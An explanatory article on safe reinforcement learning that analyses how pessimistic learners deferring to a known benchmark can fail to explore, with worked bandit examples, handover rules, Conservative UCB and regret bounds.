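# Pessimism in safe reinforcement learning: when a cautious agent keeps deferring and never improves

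## Deferring to a benchmark, and the rule for taking over

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by acting and must not do serious damage while they learn. Many designs give the learner a fallback, such as a policy already in use, a default option or a human expert. The learner defers to this fallback until it has good evidence that it can do at least as well by itself. Designers often make the learner pessimistic too, so that it judges any course of action by the worst value consistent with the evidence. This combination guards against rash choices, but it can also keep the learner from improving. Evidence about an untried action comes mostly from trying it, and a pessimistic learner has little reason to try. It may defer to the fallback forever, even though a better policy exists.

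### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and then faces a new state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines the *value* of a policy as the total reward it collects on average from a given starting point, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. At first, the agent does not know what rewards its actions will bring or how they change the state.

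The simplest version has only one state, so the agent's actions do not change its situation and its task is to choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem and the options *arms*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news website that picks a headline for each visitor and counts a click as a reward of 1. The site can record only whether the visitor clicked on the headline it showed, not what the visitor would have done with a different one. If it always shows the first headline, it cannot discover that the second is better, so it must use some of its choices for *exploration* (trying options to learn about them) and the rest for *exploitation* (taking the option that looks best so far).

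*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and the agent spends 1,000 rounds on an arm that averages 0.5, its regret is about 100. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) count an agent as learning only if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Researchers variously call the fallback a baseline, a default arm or a mentor. Here, *benchmark* covers all of these, and a *mentor* is a benchmark that chooses the learner's action at a given step when the learner consults it. *Deferral* means letting the benchmark choose. The *handover* is the point where the learner's own choice replaces the benchmark's.

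### Optimism, pessimism and what each does to the data

Suppose 60% of visitors click on a headline. The site's owners can't know whether the next visitor will click, however much data they gather, but more data reduces their uncertainty about the 60% figure. Statisticians express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, which is the sample average plus or minus a margin wide enough for the interval to contain the true average with a stated probability. In the standard formulas, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so quadrupling the data halves it. The bottom of the interval is the *lower confidence bound* and the top is the *upper confidence bound*.

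Most well-known bandit algorithms choose the arm with the highest upper bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the UCB1 margin in round t for an arm with N past trials as √(3 ln t / (2N)). If a benchmark has 1,000 trials and an average of 0.5, and an alternative has four trials and an average of 0.25, their upper bounds in round 1,004 are about 0.60 and 1.86. A learner that ranks arms by the upper bound therefore tries the alternative, despite its poor record so far. The lower bounds are about 0.40 and −1.36, so a learner that ranks arms by the lower bound stays with the benchmark. It will also stay there in the next round, because the alternative's margin widens slightly with the logarithm of t each round it goes untried.

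Optimism works as a way of exploring because its mistakes correct themselves. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) argues that, as long as the intervals are valid, the regret of an optimistic choice cannot exceed the width of the chosen arm's interval. A choice can therefore have large regret only if the arm's interval is wide, and choosing that arm yields data that narrow the interval. If a pessimistic learner's lower bound undervalues a good arm, however, the learner avoids that arm and collects no data that could raise the bound. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that under any level of pessimism, the learner gets stuck on the worse arm with a probability that does not shrink over time, and they conclude that pessimism is not a productive approach to exploration.

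Designers sometimes build pessimistic learners because they want to suppress exploration. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent whose pessimism is meant to discourage novel actions, which are where unforeseen failures lie. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. An algorithm that tries every behaviour to see what works is sound under that assumption. Without it, the algorithm can discover an irreparable harm only by causing it. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, also note that an action can be safe in a single step and still lead to states from which even the benchmark policy struggles to recover.

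A milder reason to defer is the need to protect revenue. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to improve its website but needs cash, and cannot afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. They call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the company must explore to do well in the long run, but the possible losses keep it from exploring.

### The handover rule

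Most of the designs in this literature share one test. Write B for the benchmark's value, L for the lower confidence bound on the value of the learner's own policy, and α for the fraction of the benchmark's value that the designer is prepared to lose. The learner acts on its own when

L ≥ (1 − α) × B

and defers otherwise. With α = 0, the learner must be confident of doing at least as well as the benchmark.

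Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give a clear version of this rule. The user sets a required level of performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses one fifth of a fixed set of past data to search for a promising policy, and the other four fifths to compute the lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound reaches the required level, the algorithm returns the policy. If not, it returns "No Solution Found", and whatever was running before keeps running. The split matters because testing two candidates on the same data at error probability δ each could raise the overall error rate to as much as 2δ, and a real search goes through far more than two.

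Wu and colleagues use the permitted loss α and apply the test to the running total of rewards instead of to one decision at a time. With α = 0.1, the learner's total must be at least 90% of what the benchmark would have earned. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes an agent with a small α as overly conservative.

Besides α, the designer sets a *confidence threshold*, which is how much evidence the rule requires before handover. In Thomas and colleagues' algorithm this is δ. Elsewhere it may be a minimum number of observations or, for Cohen and Hutter's agent, the share of the agent's beliefs that its worst case must cover.

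The parameter δ limits the probability of taking over with a policy that falls short, but nothing in the rule limits the probability of failing to take over with a better one. This asymmetry accounts for much of the trouble later. How often the learner misses a better policy depends on how much evidence it gets, and the rule doesn't specify where that evidence comes from.

### How many trials the rule demands

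A worked case shows what the rule asks for. The benchmark pays 0.5 on average, and the learner knows this. The alternative truly pays 0.6, and the learner does not know it. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far a sample average strays from the true one, gives a margin after n trials of

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With a single arm under test, this margin is the same one that Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract from the average in their pessimistic bandit algorithm. Suppose the sample average is exactly 0.6, and let g be the gap between that average and the bar. The lower bound reaches the bar once the margin shrinks to g, which takes n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2g²) trials.

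| Sample average | Bar to reach | δ | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 185 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 381 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.05 | about 18,400 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 (α = 0.1) | 0.05 | 82 |

Cutting the error probability δ by a factor of 50 only about doubles the number of trials, because that number depends on δ logarithmically. It also grows with the inverse square of the gap, so an advantage one tenth the size takes a hundred times the data. Loosening δ would speed up handover, but in most cases the size of the improvement on offer matters far more.

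A permitted loss of 10% lowers the threshold to 0.45 and reduces the 185 trials to 82. An alternative that is only as good as the benchmark can then pass after about 740 trials, whereas with α = 0 it can pass only through a lucky run of data. However, an alternative slightly worse than the benchmark can also pass.

These figures are rough and may be too high or too low. Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards that are always 0 or 1, the usual normal approximation at 95% confidence would need about 93 trials instead of 185, but its guarantee is only approximate. However, after 185 trials the sample average will be below 0.6 about half the time, and the learner will have to continue. To be 95% sure of passing, by the same inequality, it should plan for about 740 trials.

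The figure of 185 trials also holds only if the learner checks the bound once, at a moment fixed in advance. If it checks after every trial and takes over the first time the test succeeds, a lucky run is more likely to trigger a takeover. Wu and colleagues therefore use a wider margin that holds in all rounds at once; in its simplest form, the logarithm contains the cube of the trial count. A simple way to get the same protection here is to split δ among the checks, allowing δ/(n(n+1)) for the check after trial n. These shares add up to at most δ however long the learner continues. The requirement then rises from 185 trials to about 860.

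Even 860 trials is not much for a website with heavy traffic, but every entry in the table counts trials of the alternative, and each deferral is a trial of the benchmark. After a thousand deferrals, the learner could estimate the benchmark's average to within about 0.04 but would know no more about the alternative than on the first day. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm gives an arm missing from the data an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so its lower bound is −1, which is too low to replace a benchmark worth 0.5.

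In some problems, the learner can find out about the alternatives even while it defers. Slivkins distinguishes bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, from settings where it sees more. An investor who holds one stock can see how every other stock changed that day. A shop that makes a sale at one price can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price. Wu and colleagues report from earlier work that when the learner sees all the rewards, it can protect a default action while giving up almost nothing. Data recorded earlier can also help if they have good *coverage*, meaning that they include the actions a better policy would take. If the learner has neither source of information, somebody has to try the alternatives to find out how good they are.

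### Three outcomes that look alike

*Permanent deferral* is deferral that never ends although a better policy exists. Suppose the learner in the worked case tries the alternative three times and gets no reward, which happens with probability 0.064 if each trial gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its lower bound on the alternative's average reward is now far below 0.5, so it goes back to the benchmark and never tries the alternative again. It then loses 0.1 per round on average, or 100,000 over a million rounds. This regret grows in proportion to time, which is failure by Wu and colleagues' standard. A high rate of deferral is not by itself a fault, because deferring for ever loses no reward when the benchmark is the best arm.

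For quite a while, a *long delay* can be hard to tell from a case where the learner has stopped collecting trials. Suppose the designer makes the learner try the alternative once every hundred rounds. Collecting 185 trials then takes 18,500 rounds, and collecting the 18,400 needed for an advantage of 0.01 takes 1.84 million. At round 10,000, the learner is deferring 99% of the time and has yet to take over, but its count of trials is rising and the lower bound will eventually rise too. Waiting is enough to reach the handover, and a tighter margin or a larger permitted loss will bring it sooner. These remedies aren't dependable for a learner that stopped after three trials. Waiting adds no new observations, and recomputing the bound from those three may well leave it below the bar.

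The remaining case is a learner that stops deferring but never surpasses the benchmark. The handover rule only requires a policy at least as good as the benchmark, so a faithful copy satisfies it. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) analyses a family of algorithms that penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. When the penalty is strong enough, the algorithm becomes identical to imitation, and the learner makes every decision itself but chooses what its teacher would have chosen. Cohen and Hutter's main performance result also allows this outcome. It shows that the probability of their agent consulting its mentor goes to zero and that the agent's value approaches at least the mentor's, but it doesn't guarantee anything higher. A falling rate of deferral is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Measuring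 improvement requires comparing the learner's value with the benchmark's.

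## A pessimistic learner with one known option and one unknown

A pessimistic learner can defer permanently even with only two arms. It knows the average reward B of one arm, the benchmark, and has seen only a few trials of the other. Its lower bound L on the unknown arm is the sample average minus the Hoeffding margin, and it tries that arm again only if L ≥ B. If L falls below B, the learner defers to the benchmark. Deferring adds no trials of the unknown arm, so L stays the same and the learner defers in every later round.

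### Ten trials

In the earlier worked case, the benchmark gives a reward of 0.5, and the unknown arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The learner starts with results from ten trials of the unknown arm. At δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.43, so the sample average must be at least 0.93, which requires ten successes. The probability of this is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% of the time, the learner chooses the benchmark from the start and never tries the unknown arm. This happens even after nine successes, because the lower bound is then 0.47, still below the benchmark's 0.5.

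Even ten successes in the first ten trials don't help much. If the eleventh trial fails, which happens 40% of the time, the lower bound drops to 0.4996 and the learner goes back to the benchmark.

A learner that compares the plain average with 0.5 needs only five successes, and is stuck at once with probability of about 17%. It can also get stuck later, if failures ever outnumber successes. By the standard gambler's-ruin formula, the total probability of getting stuck, at once or later, is about 41%. Ignoring uncertainty is therefore a poor policy too, but it leaves a better than even chance of staying with the better arm, compared with less than 0.4% for the pessimist.

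Adjusting the pessimist's settings changes less than one might hope:

| Rule applied after ten trials | Successes needed | Stuck at once |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, δ = 0.05 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Same, with an exact binomial interval | 9 | 95.4% |
| Same as the first row, with a permitted loss of 10% | 9 | 95.4% |
| Lower bound, δ = 0.5 | 8 | 83.3% |
| Plain average | 5 | 16.6% |

The fourth row uses an error probability of one half, which is a very weak confidence requirement, and the learner still gets stuck five times in six. Adding initial data helps far more than weakening the requirement. With 100 initial trials, the learner at δ = 0.05 needs 64 successes and gets stuck immediately about 76% of the time. With 185 trials the figure is about 47%, and with 740 it is about 0.3%. But someone has to run those trials before the learner starts, and the learner would not have run them by following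 its own rule.

Pessimism does help when the unknown arm is bad. If that arm's average reward were 0.4, the plain-average learner would go on to try it with a probability of about 37%, and the pessimist with a probability of about 0.01%. The pessimist avoids bad trials because it almost never tries the unknown arm, whether the arm is good or bad.

### Short-sighted customers

The example might give this result only because it has just ten trials. Banihashem and colleagues analyse a more general model, in which a stream of T customers choose between two products. Each customer reads all past reviews, buys once, leaves a review of 1 or 0 and never returns, so nobody has a reason to experiment for the sake of later customers. Each product starts with N₀ reviews. An algorithm that never plans ahead behaves exactly like this stream of customers, so the results also apply to bandit learners.

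Each customer gives each product a score and buys the one with the higher score. The score can fall anywhere in an interval that extends √(η/n) on either side of the product's average rating, where n is its number of reviews and η (eta) is a fixed number that sets the interval's width. Pessimists use the bottom of the interval, optimists use the top, and customers with η = 0 use the average itself. The margin in the ten-trial example corresponds to an η of about 1.84.

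The failure that Banihashem and colleagues look for is a stark one, in which no customer ever buys the better product. If the products' true averages differ by Δ, they prove that this happens with probability of at least

C₁ × √((1 + η)/N₀) × e^(−C₂(η + N₀Δ²))

The constants C₁ and C₂ depend only on how far the true averages stay from 0 and 1. The formula doesn't include the number of customers, T. Regret is at least Δ times this probability times T, so it grows in proportion to T, while the regret of a good bandit algorithm grows with the logarithm of T.

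The proof depends on two unlucky events happening together. The initial reviews of the better product are low, and the worse product's average never falls below a slightly higher level, however many people buy it. These events involve separate products, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply. When both occur, the worse product always looks preferable, so no one buys the better product and its average stays at its low initial value.

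For pessimists, Banihashem and colleagues prove a separate result, their Theorem 3.12, in which η drops out of the formula:

C₁/√N₀ × e^(−C₂N₀Δ²)

This is the same minimum they prove for customers who use the plain average. It holds for any degree of pessimism, even if the degree varies between customers, provided N₀ is large enough relative to the highest η. If N₀ is also small relative to 1/Δ², the minimum is roughly proportional to 1/√N₀, so quadrupling the initial reviews only halves it. The obvious argument for failure relies on every initial trial of the better arm failing, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with N₀. It is about 0.0001 in the ten-trial example.

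The theorem shows that regret grows linearly, but it doesn't predict how often a given learner fails, because its constants are unspecified and it requires a large N₀. For arms with mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and η = 1.84, it requires about 740 initial trials of each arm, and by then the better arm is usually easy to identify. The result matters more when the gap is small. With mean rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the better arm still has the lower average about a third of the time after 1,000 trials of each.

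### Why a known benchmark makes it worse

Theorem 3.12 seems to clash with the ten-trial example. Under the theorem, pessimists have the same minimum failure probability as customers who use plain averages, but in the example pessimism raises the chance of getting stuck immediately from 17% to 99.4%.

The difference comes from which arms are penalized. In the customers' model, both products start with N₀ reviews, so a pessimist subtracts the same margin from both averages, and the margins cancel. If both arms in the example had ten trials, the pessimist and the plain-average learner would make the same first choice. About 25% of the time, the better arm would have the lower average, and both learners would start with the worse one.

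When the learner knows the benchmark's value, it subtracts nothing from that value but subtracts 0.43 from the alternative's. Knowing the value is equivalent to having infinitely many trials of the benchmark. This imbalance is almost built into handover designs, because the benchmark is typically a policy with a long record and the alternative is new.

The imbalance also develops over time when both arms start with ten trials each. Suppose the learner first picks the worse arm and stays with it for 90 rounds. That arm then has 100 trials and a margin of about 0.14, while the other arm still has ten trials and a margin of 0.43. If the worse arm's average is 0.5, the learner will switch to the better arm only if that arm had at least eight successes in its ten trials. For a plain-average learner, five would be enough. So pessimists may well get stuck more often than plain-average learners even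 in the customers' model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives only a minimum.

Pessimism is a sound way to choose based on a fixed dataset that no choice can add to, but using the same rule to decide which data to collect causes trouble.

### Planning ahead does not remove the trap

Both the pessimist and the customers consider only the next reward. A learner that considered later rewards would see some value in trying an arm that is likely to disappoint, because it might turn out to be better. Such planning might prevent permanent deferral.

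Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a firm that does not know how demand for its product depends on the price. The firm experiments optimally given its beliefs, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and values future profit somewhat less than present profit. According to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*, he found that such a firm may end up charging the wrong price and never learn from the mistake. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, note that Rothschild's firm picks from a finite set of prices, and that McLennan (1984) found the same outcome with a continuous range of prices. They call the discounting of future profit crucial to McLennan's analysis.

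A simple example shows why discounting matters. Suppose the benchmark gives a reward of 0.5 each round, and the unknown arm gives either 0.6 every time or nothing every time, so one trial reveals which. The learner values each round's reward at 90% of the same reward one round earlier. If the arm is good, the learner gains 0.1 in every round from now on, which is worth 1 in total. If the arm is bad, the learner loses 0.5 once. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if the learner thinks the arm has at least a one-third chance of being good. A learner that puts the chance at 20% never tries the arm. If its beliefs are accurate, it misses a better arm one time in five, even though its choice is optimal given its beliefs and discounting. With a discount factor of 99%, the required probability falls to about 5%. A more patient learner will try the arm at lower probabilities, but any fixed discount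 factor leaves some beliefs at which it won't. When rewards are noisy, a few unlucky trials can lead a learner to such beliefs, and it then stops trying the arm.

Rothschild's firm fails in a different way from the pessimist. The firm considers what it might learn from a trial and decides that the information isn't worth what it would give up to get it. The pessimist in the ten-trial example never makes that comparison, so it would turn down the eleventh trial even if a million rounds remained in which to use the result.

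Short-sighted Bayesian learners do worse than Rothschild's firm. Banihashem and colleagues study one that starts with correct beliefs about how the two arms' average rewards are distributed, and expects one average to be 0.1 higher than the other. They prove that, with probability at least 0.1, it never tries the less promising arm. This bound has no unspecified constants. Never trying that arm is often right, since it may really be worse. But if the learner's initial beliefs rule out no combination of averages, it skips the better arm often enough for expected regret to grow linearly.

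Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller charges the price it expects to be best and learns nothing from the result. The probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1 both formulas give 0.5, so the seller's beliefs don't change whether or not the customer buys. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds, a price of 1 maximises its expected revenue from the next customer, so it charges 1, learns nothing and charges 1 again. It earns 0.5 per customer on average, when it could earn about 0.54 with the best price under the first formula and 0.53 under the second. An agent that defers to a known benchmark also learns nothing about the alternative, because the benchmark's rewards don't depend on whether the alternative is better or worse.

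In that setting, Harrison and colleagues prove that a policy identifies the right formula exponentially fast if its prices stay far enough from the uninformative one that the two formulas always predict clearly different sales. They also describe two modified versions of short-sighted pricing whose total loss relative to a seller who knows the right formula stays below a constant, however many customers arrive.

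### Exploring within short episodes

Real users often make several choices in a row, which gives them a private reason to explore. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) extends the customers' model to such users. Each newcomer controls an episode of m consecutive rounds and plans them optimally, starting from shared beliefs and the full record of everyone before them. One motivating case is people who repeatedly attempt a task with an AI system and share what worked. A newcomer may try an unfamiliar arm in the first round to learn whether to use it in the rest, and these small experiments could accumulate in the shared record.

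For any fixed episode length, there is a positive probability that newcomers try the better arm only a limited number of times and then drop it for good, even though it is better by a clear margin. Expected regret therefore grows linearly again. This result holds for every choice of initial beliefs within the model, and whether newcomers care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one.

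In the model, each choice of an arm carries a cost, which can be very small, and newcomers may skip a round. The cost keeps them from exploring when they have almost nothing to gain from it. The main result covers only two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Banihashem and colleagues give an example outside these conditions in which the failure disappears. The two arms have fixed payoffs, and each newcomer gets two rounds and cares only about the better of their two rewards. The first newcomer tries both arms, since doing so loses them nothing, and from then on everybody knows both payoffs.

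A fixed episode length limits the value of information much as discounting does in Rothschild's model. After enough bad luck with an arm, too few rounds remain in the episode to make another trial worthwhile. Every later newcomer starts from the same record with the same number of rounds, so each also decides against trying the arm.

### What escape costs

The simplest fix is to rank the unknown arm by its upper bound. In the ten-trial example, the upper bound falls below 0.5 only if all ten trials fail, which has a probability of about 0.01%. The learner loses reward under this rule if the unknown arm is worse than the known one. If the unknown arm's mean reward is 0.4 and the sample average stays close to that, the learner keeps trying it until the margin shrinks to 0.1. This takes 185 trials, 175 more than it started with, and loses about 17.5 in reward. A pessimist that keeps choosing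 the known arm when the unknown arm's mean reward is 0.6 loses that much every 175 rounds, for as long as it runs.

Banihashem and colleagues show in the customers' model that the probability of failure falls exponentially as the optimists' level of optimism, η, rises. But the probability stays positive at any fixed η, so regret still grows linearly. To remove the linear term, η has to increase with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does in UCB1.

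Only some choices need to be optimistic. In a further result, each customer is an optimist with probability q and may otherwise be as pessimistic as the model allows. The optimists try the better product often enough to narrow its interval, and then even the pessimists choose it. However, the part of the regret bound that covers exploration grows by a factor of 1/q. A single learner could do the same if it ranked arms by their upper bounds in a random 1% of rounds and by their lower bounds in the rest.

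Forced exploration is cruder, because the learner tries the unknown arm on a schedule, regardless of its estimates. If it tries the arm once every hundred rounds and the arm yields 0.4, it loses about 1,000 in reward over a million rounds, and the loss continues at that rate indefinitely. If it instead tries the arm in round t with probability 1/√t, it makes about 2,000 trials in a million rounds and loses about 200. The trials become rarer but never stop, so if the arm yields more than 0.5, its lower bound eventually passes 0.5.

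Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that use plain averages do well without deliberate exploration, because customers differ so much that each product suits somebody and therefore gets tried. Those results require strong assumptions about how rewards depend on the customer, and they concern learners without a pessimistic penalty.

All these figures count lost reward, which is the wrong measure if a single bad trial can do irreparable damage. Suppose each trial of the unknown arm has a one in a thousand chance of doing such damage. The optimist's 175 extra trials then carry a total risk of about 16%, and the thinning schedule's 2,000 trials carry about 86%. A pessimist that stays with the benchmark avoids that risk but never finds out whether the arm was safe. Where losses are recoverable, the designer can cap their total and let the learner explore within the cap,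 as Wu and colleagues do.

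## Conservative bandits and the budget for exploration

In Wu and colleagues' problem, deferring builds up a budget that the learner can use to explore. The learner chooses among K alternative arms and a default arm, whose known average reward μ₀ is the benchmark. It may lose at most a fraction α of the benchmark, so its total expected reward after every round t must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. This total uses the true average reward of each arm chosen, so luck in the draws doesn't affect it. The *budget* is the amount by which the total exceeds the minimum.

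Each play of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget. Each play of an alternative with average reward μ changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ₀ on average, so the budget shrinks if μ is below the permitted minimum, (1 − α)μ₀. Deferring gained the pessimist nothing in the two-armed example, but here it builds the budget that lets the agent try alternatives.

### The price of a trial

Suppose the default arm has an average reward of 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each default play adds 0.05 to the exploration budget. The learner has no data on an untried arm, so it assumes an average reward of zero, the lowest the problem allows, and a trial uses 0.45 of the budget. The learner therefore needs nine default plays for one trial. In general, it needs (1 − α)/α default plays per trial, whatever the default's average reward.

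| α | Added by a default play | Cost of a trial counted as zero | Default plays per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | no number suffices |

With α = 0, the budget is still zero after a million default plays, and the first trial of an alternative would take it to −0.5. The learner therefore defers permanently unless data from elsewhere raise some alternative's lower bound to 0.5.

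A tiny α can be as bad in practice. With 10,000 rounds and α = 1/10,000, the learner must play the default 9,999 times before its first trial, so the trial comes in the last round, when it is too late to use the result. Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard" once α shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds, because the learner can then explore only a fixed amount, however long the run.

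### How Conservative UCB chooses

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, goes through the same steps in every round:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for each alternative, and never lets the lower bound drop below zero. For the default, both bounds equal μ₀.
2. It takes the arm with the highest upper bound as its candidate, as ordinary UCB would.
3. It works out a lower bound on the budget if it plays the candidate. To do this it adds up the current lower bounds of all the arms it has played, once per play, adds the candidate's, and subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t.
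4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default.

The learner thus chooses what to try optimistically and checks pessimistically whether the exploration budget allows it. Step 3 uses current bounds for old plays, so a trial that counted as zero when the learner made it can count for more later, once further data have raised that arm's lower bound.

Suppose a single alternative pays 0.6, its sample average stays at exactly 0.6, and δ = 0.05. Under the simplest margin in Wu and colleagues' paper, √(2 ln(n³/δ)/n) after n trials, the lower bound is zero until the 93rd trial. Each of the first 93 trials therefore requires nine default plays, or 837 in all. Later trials require fewer. The learner stops playing the default after about 650 trials of the alternative and 1,470 plays of the default. The lower bound is then only about 0.34, still short of the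 0.45 minimum, but each further trial raises the bound for all 650 earlier trials, and that total gain exceeds the new trial's own shortfall.

Those 1,470 default plays lose 147 in reward compared with playing the better arm throughout. At α = 0.01, the same calculation gives about 23,200 default plays and a loss of 2,320. The number of default plays also depends heavily on the width of the margin. Wu and colleagues' formula allows for noisier rewards than those confined between 0 and 1. Half the margin would be enough for rewards in that range, and halving it cuts the 1,470 default plays to about 290.

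### What the regret bounds say

Let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i's average falls short of the best arm's, and Δ₀ the default's shortfall. Let L be the logarithmic factor in the margin, which grows slowly with the number of rounds n. With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB keeps within its budget at all times and its regret is at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) × Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

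The first sum is the ordinary regret from learning which alternatives are worse than the best arm, and α doesn't appear in it. The other two terms are the regret from playing the default, and they vanish if the default is the best arm. The ratio in the last sum never exceeds 2, because the larger of Δᵢ and Δ₀ − Δᵢ is at least half of Δ₀. The extra regret is therefore at most of order KL/(αμ₀). It grows logarithmically with n, so the share of rounds spent on the default shrinks towards zero for any fixed α above zero.

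A cruder method, Wu and colleagues' BudgetFirst, plays the default until the budget is large enough to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB might incur, then runs UCB without further checks. Under BudgetFirst, the constraint multiplies the main regret term by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the running example, whereas under Conservative UCB it only adds a term.

No algorithm that satisfies the constraint can avoid the dependence on 1/α. Wu and colleagues prove that, if n is large enough, any such algorithm has, for some set of arms, an expected regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5 αμ₀) and √(Kn/51.5). This bound holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only in the final round. Conservative UCB matches the bound in the worst case, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

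The theorems are a better guide to how regret grows than to its size. For about the first 90,000 rounds of the run above, the upper bound is higher than the loss from never leaving the default, so it guarantees nothing useful. The calculated loss of 147 is far from both the upper bound and the part of the lower bound that contains α, which is about 0.4.

### Simulations

Wu and colleagues tested a default with an average reward of 0.5 against one alternative averaging 0.6 and three averaging 0.4, with about 4,000 runs for each setting. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB's regret rose above ordinary UCB's as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, it became nearly as good as UCB as the runs got longer. A version that had to estimate the default's average reward did only slightly worse than one that knew it. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had much lower regret, but it achieved this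 by breaking the constraint in the early rounds.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to learners that offer two items at a time and see only which one the user prefers. It measures safety as the total value of the better item in each pair, divided by the total value the default item would have provided. In two experiments, the safety constraint increased regret, but by far less than always choosing the default did. In the first, the conservative learner's ratio never dropped below 0.991. Its regret was 1.39 times that of the unconstrained learner, while a learner that always chose the default had 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret. In the second, the unconstrained learner began with a mean ratio of 0.862 and stayed below the required level for about 190 rounds. The conservative learner's ratio stayed at or above 1.014 throughout, with 2.69 times the unconstrained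 learner's regret. Always choosing the default led to 2.47 times the conservative learner's regret.

Comparisons of conservative bandit algorithms depend heavily on the choice of default. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), which studies rewards that an adversary may choose, includes Conservative UCB as a baseline and gives it the best fixed arm in hindsight as its default. Always deferring to that arm is close to optimal, so Conservative UCB is a strong competitor in this test, but the test can't show how well the algorithm moves away from a poor default.

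### Tightening the estimate of the budget

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that Conservative UCB often plays the default for far longer than the constraint requires. They compared it with a hypothetical version that knows the true budget. In their simulation, that version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while Conservative UCB had much more. Nearly all of the extra regret therefore came from the learner underestimating its budget, and very little came from the constraint itself.

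The underestimate comes from deducting a separate margin for each arm. If ten arms have 100 trials each, the calculation treats all ten sample averages as too high at once. Garcelon and colleagues instead add up the rewards the learner has received and subtract a single margin from the total. Since margins on totals grow with the square root of the number of trials, one margin for 1,000 trials is about a third of the sum of ten margins for 100 trials each. This advantage disappears when there is only one alternative. Garcelon and colleagues say they can't prove that their estimate is always tighter.

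Garcelon and colleagues also change what happens when the candidate arm would exceed the budget. Conservative UCB then plays the default, even though another arm might fit within it. Their algorithm checks every arm against the budget and plays the one with the highest upper bound among those that pass, as long as that bound is at least the default's value. Wu and colleagues had suggested playing the arm with the highest lower bound instead, which builds the budget quickly but tends to pick arms the learner already knows well.

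Garcelon and colleagues tested both changes on 70 random problems with ten arms, using the fourth-best arm as the default, α = 0.05 and a million rounds. They reported that on the problem where their algorithm had its smallest advantage, the single margin cut regret by 43%, the new choice of arm cut it by 12%, and both together cut it by more than 51%.

In a linear bandit, by contrast, each arm is a list of numerical features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. In this setting, the choice of arm accounted for most of the improvement and reduced regret by 38%. In 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds of a related test, the learner found an arm within its exploration budget that was neither its first choice nor the default. It would otherwise have played the default in those rounds.

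They also simulated joke recommendations using the ratings of 19,181 people who had each rated the same 40 jokes. With the tenth-best joke as the default and α = 0.01, their algorithm had less than half the regret of the one from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*.

More recent simulations suggest that a learner can also be too cautious because it doesn't know the default's value either. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, considers a candidate identical to the default, with both averages somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. At α = 0.1, a learner that bounds them separately compares 0.4 with 90% of 0.6 and concludes that the candidate might reduce the budget by 0.14, although an identical arm must add at least 0.04. Cheng instead bounds the difference directly, so that any uncertainty the two arms share cancels out.

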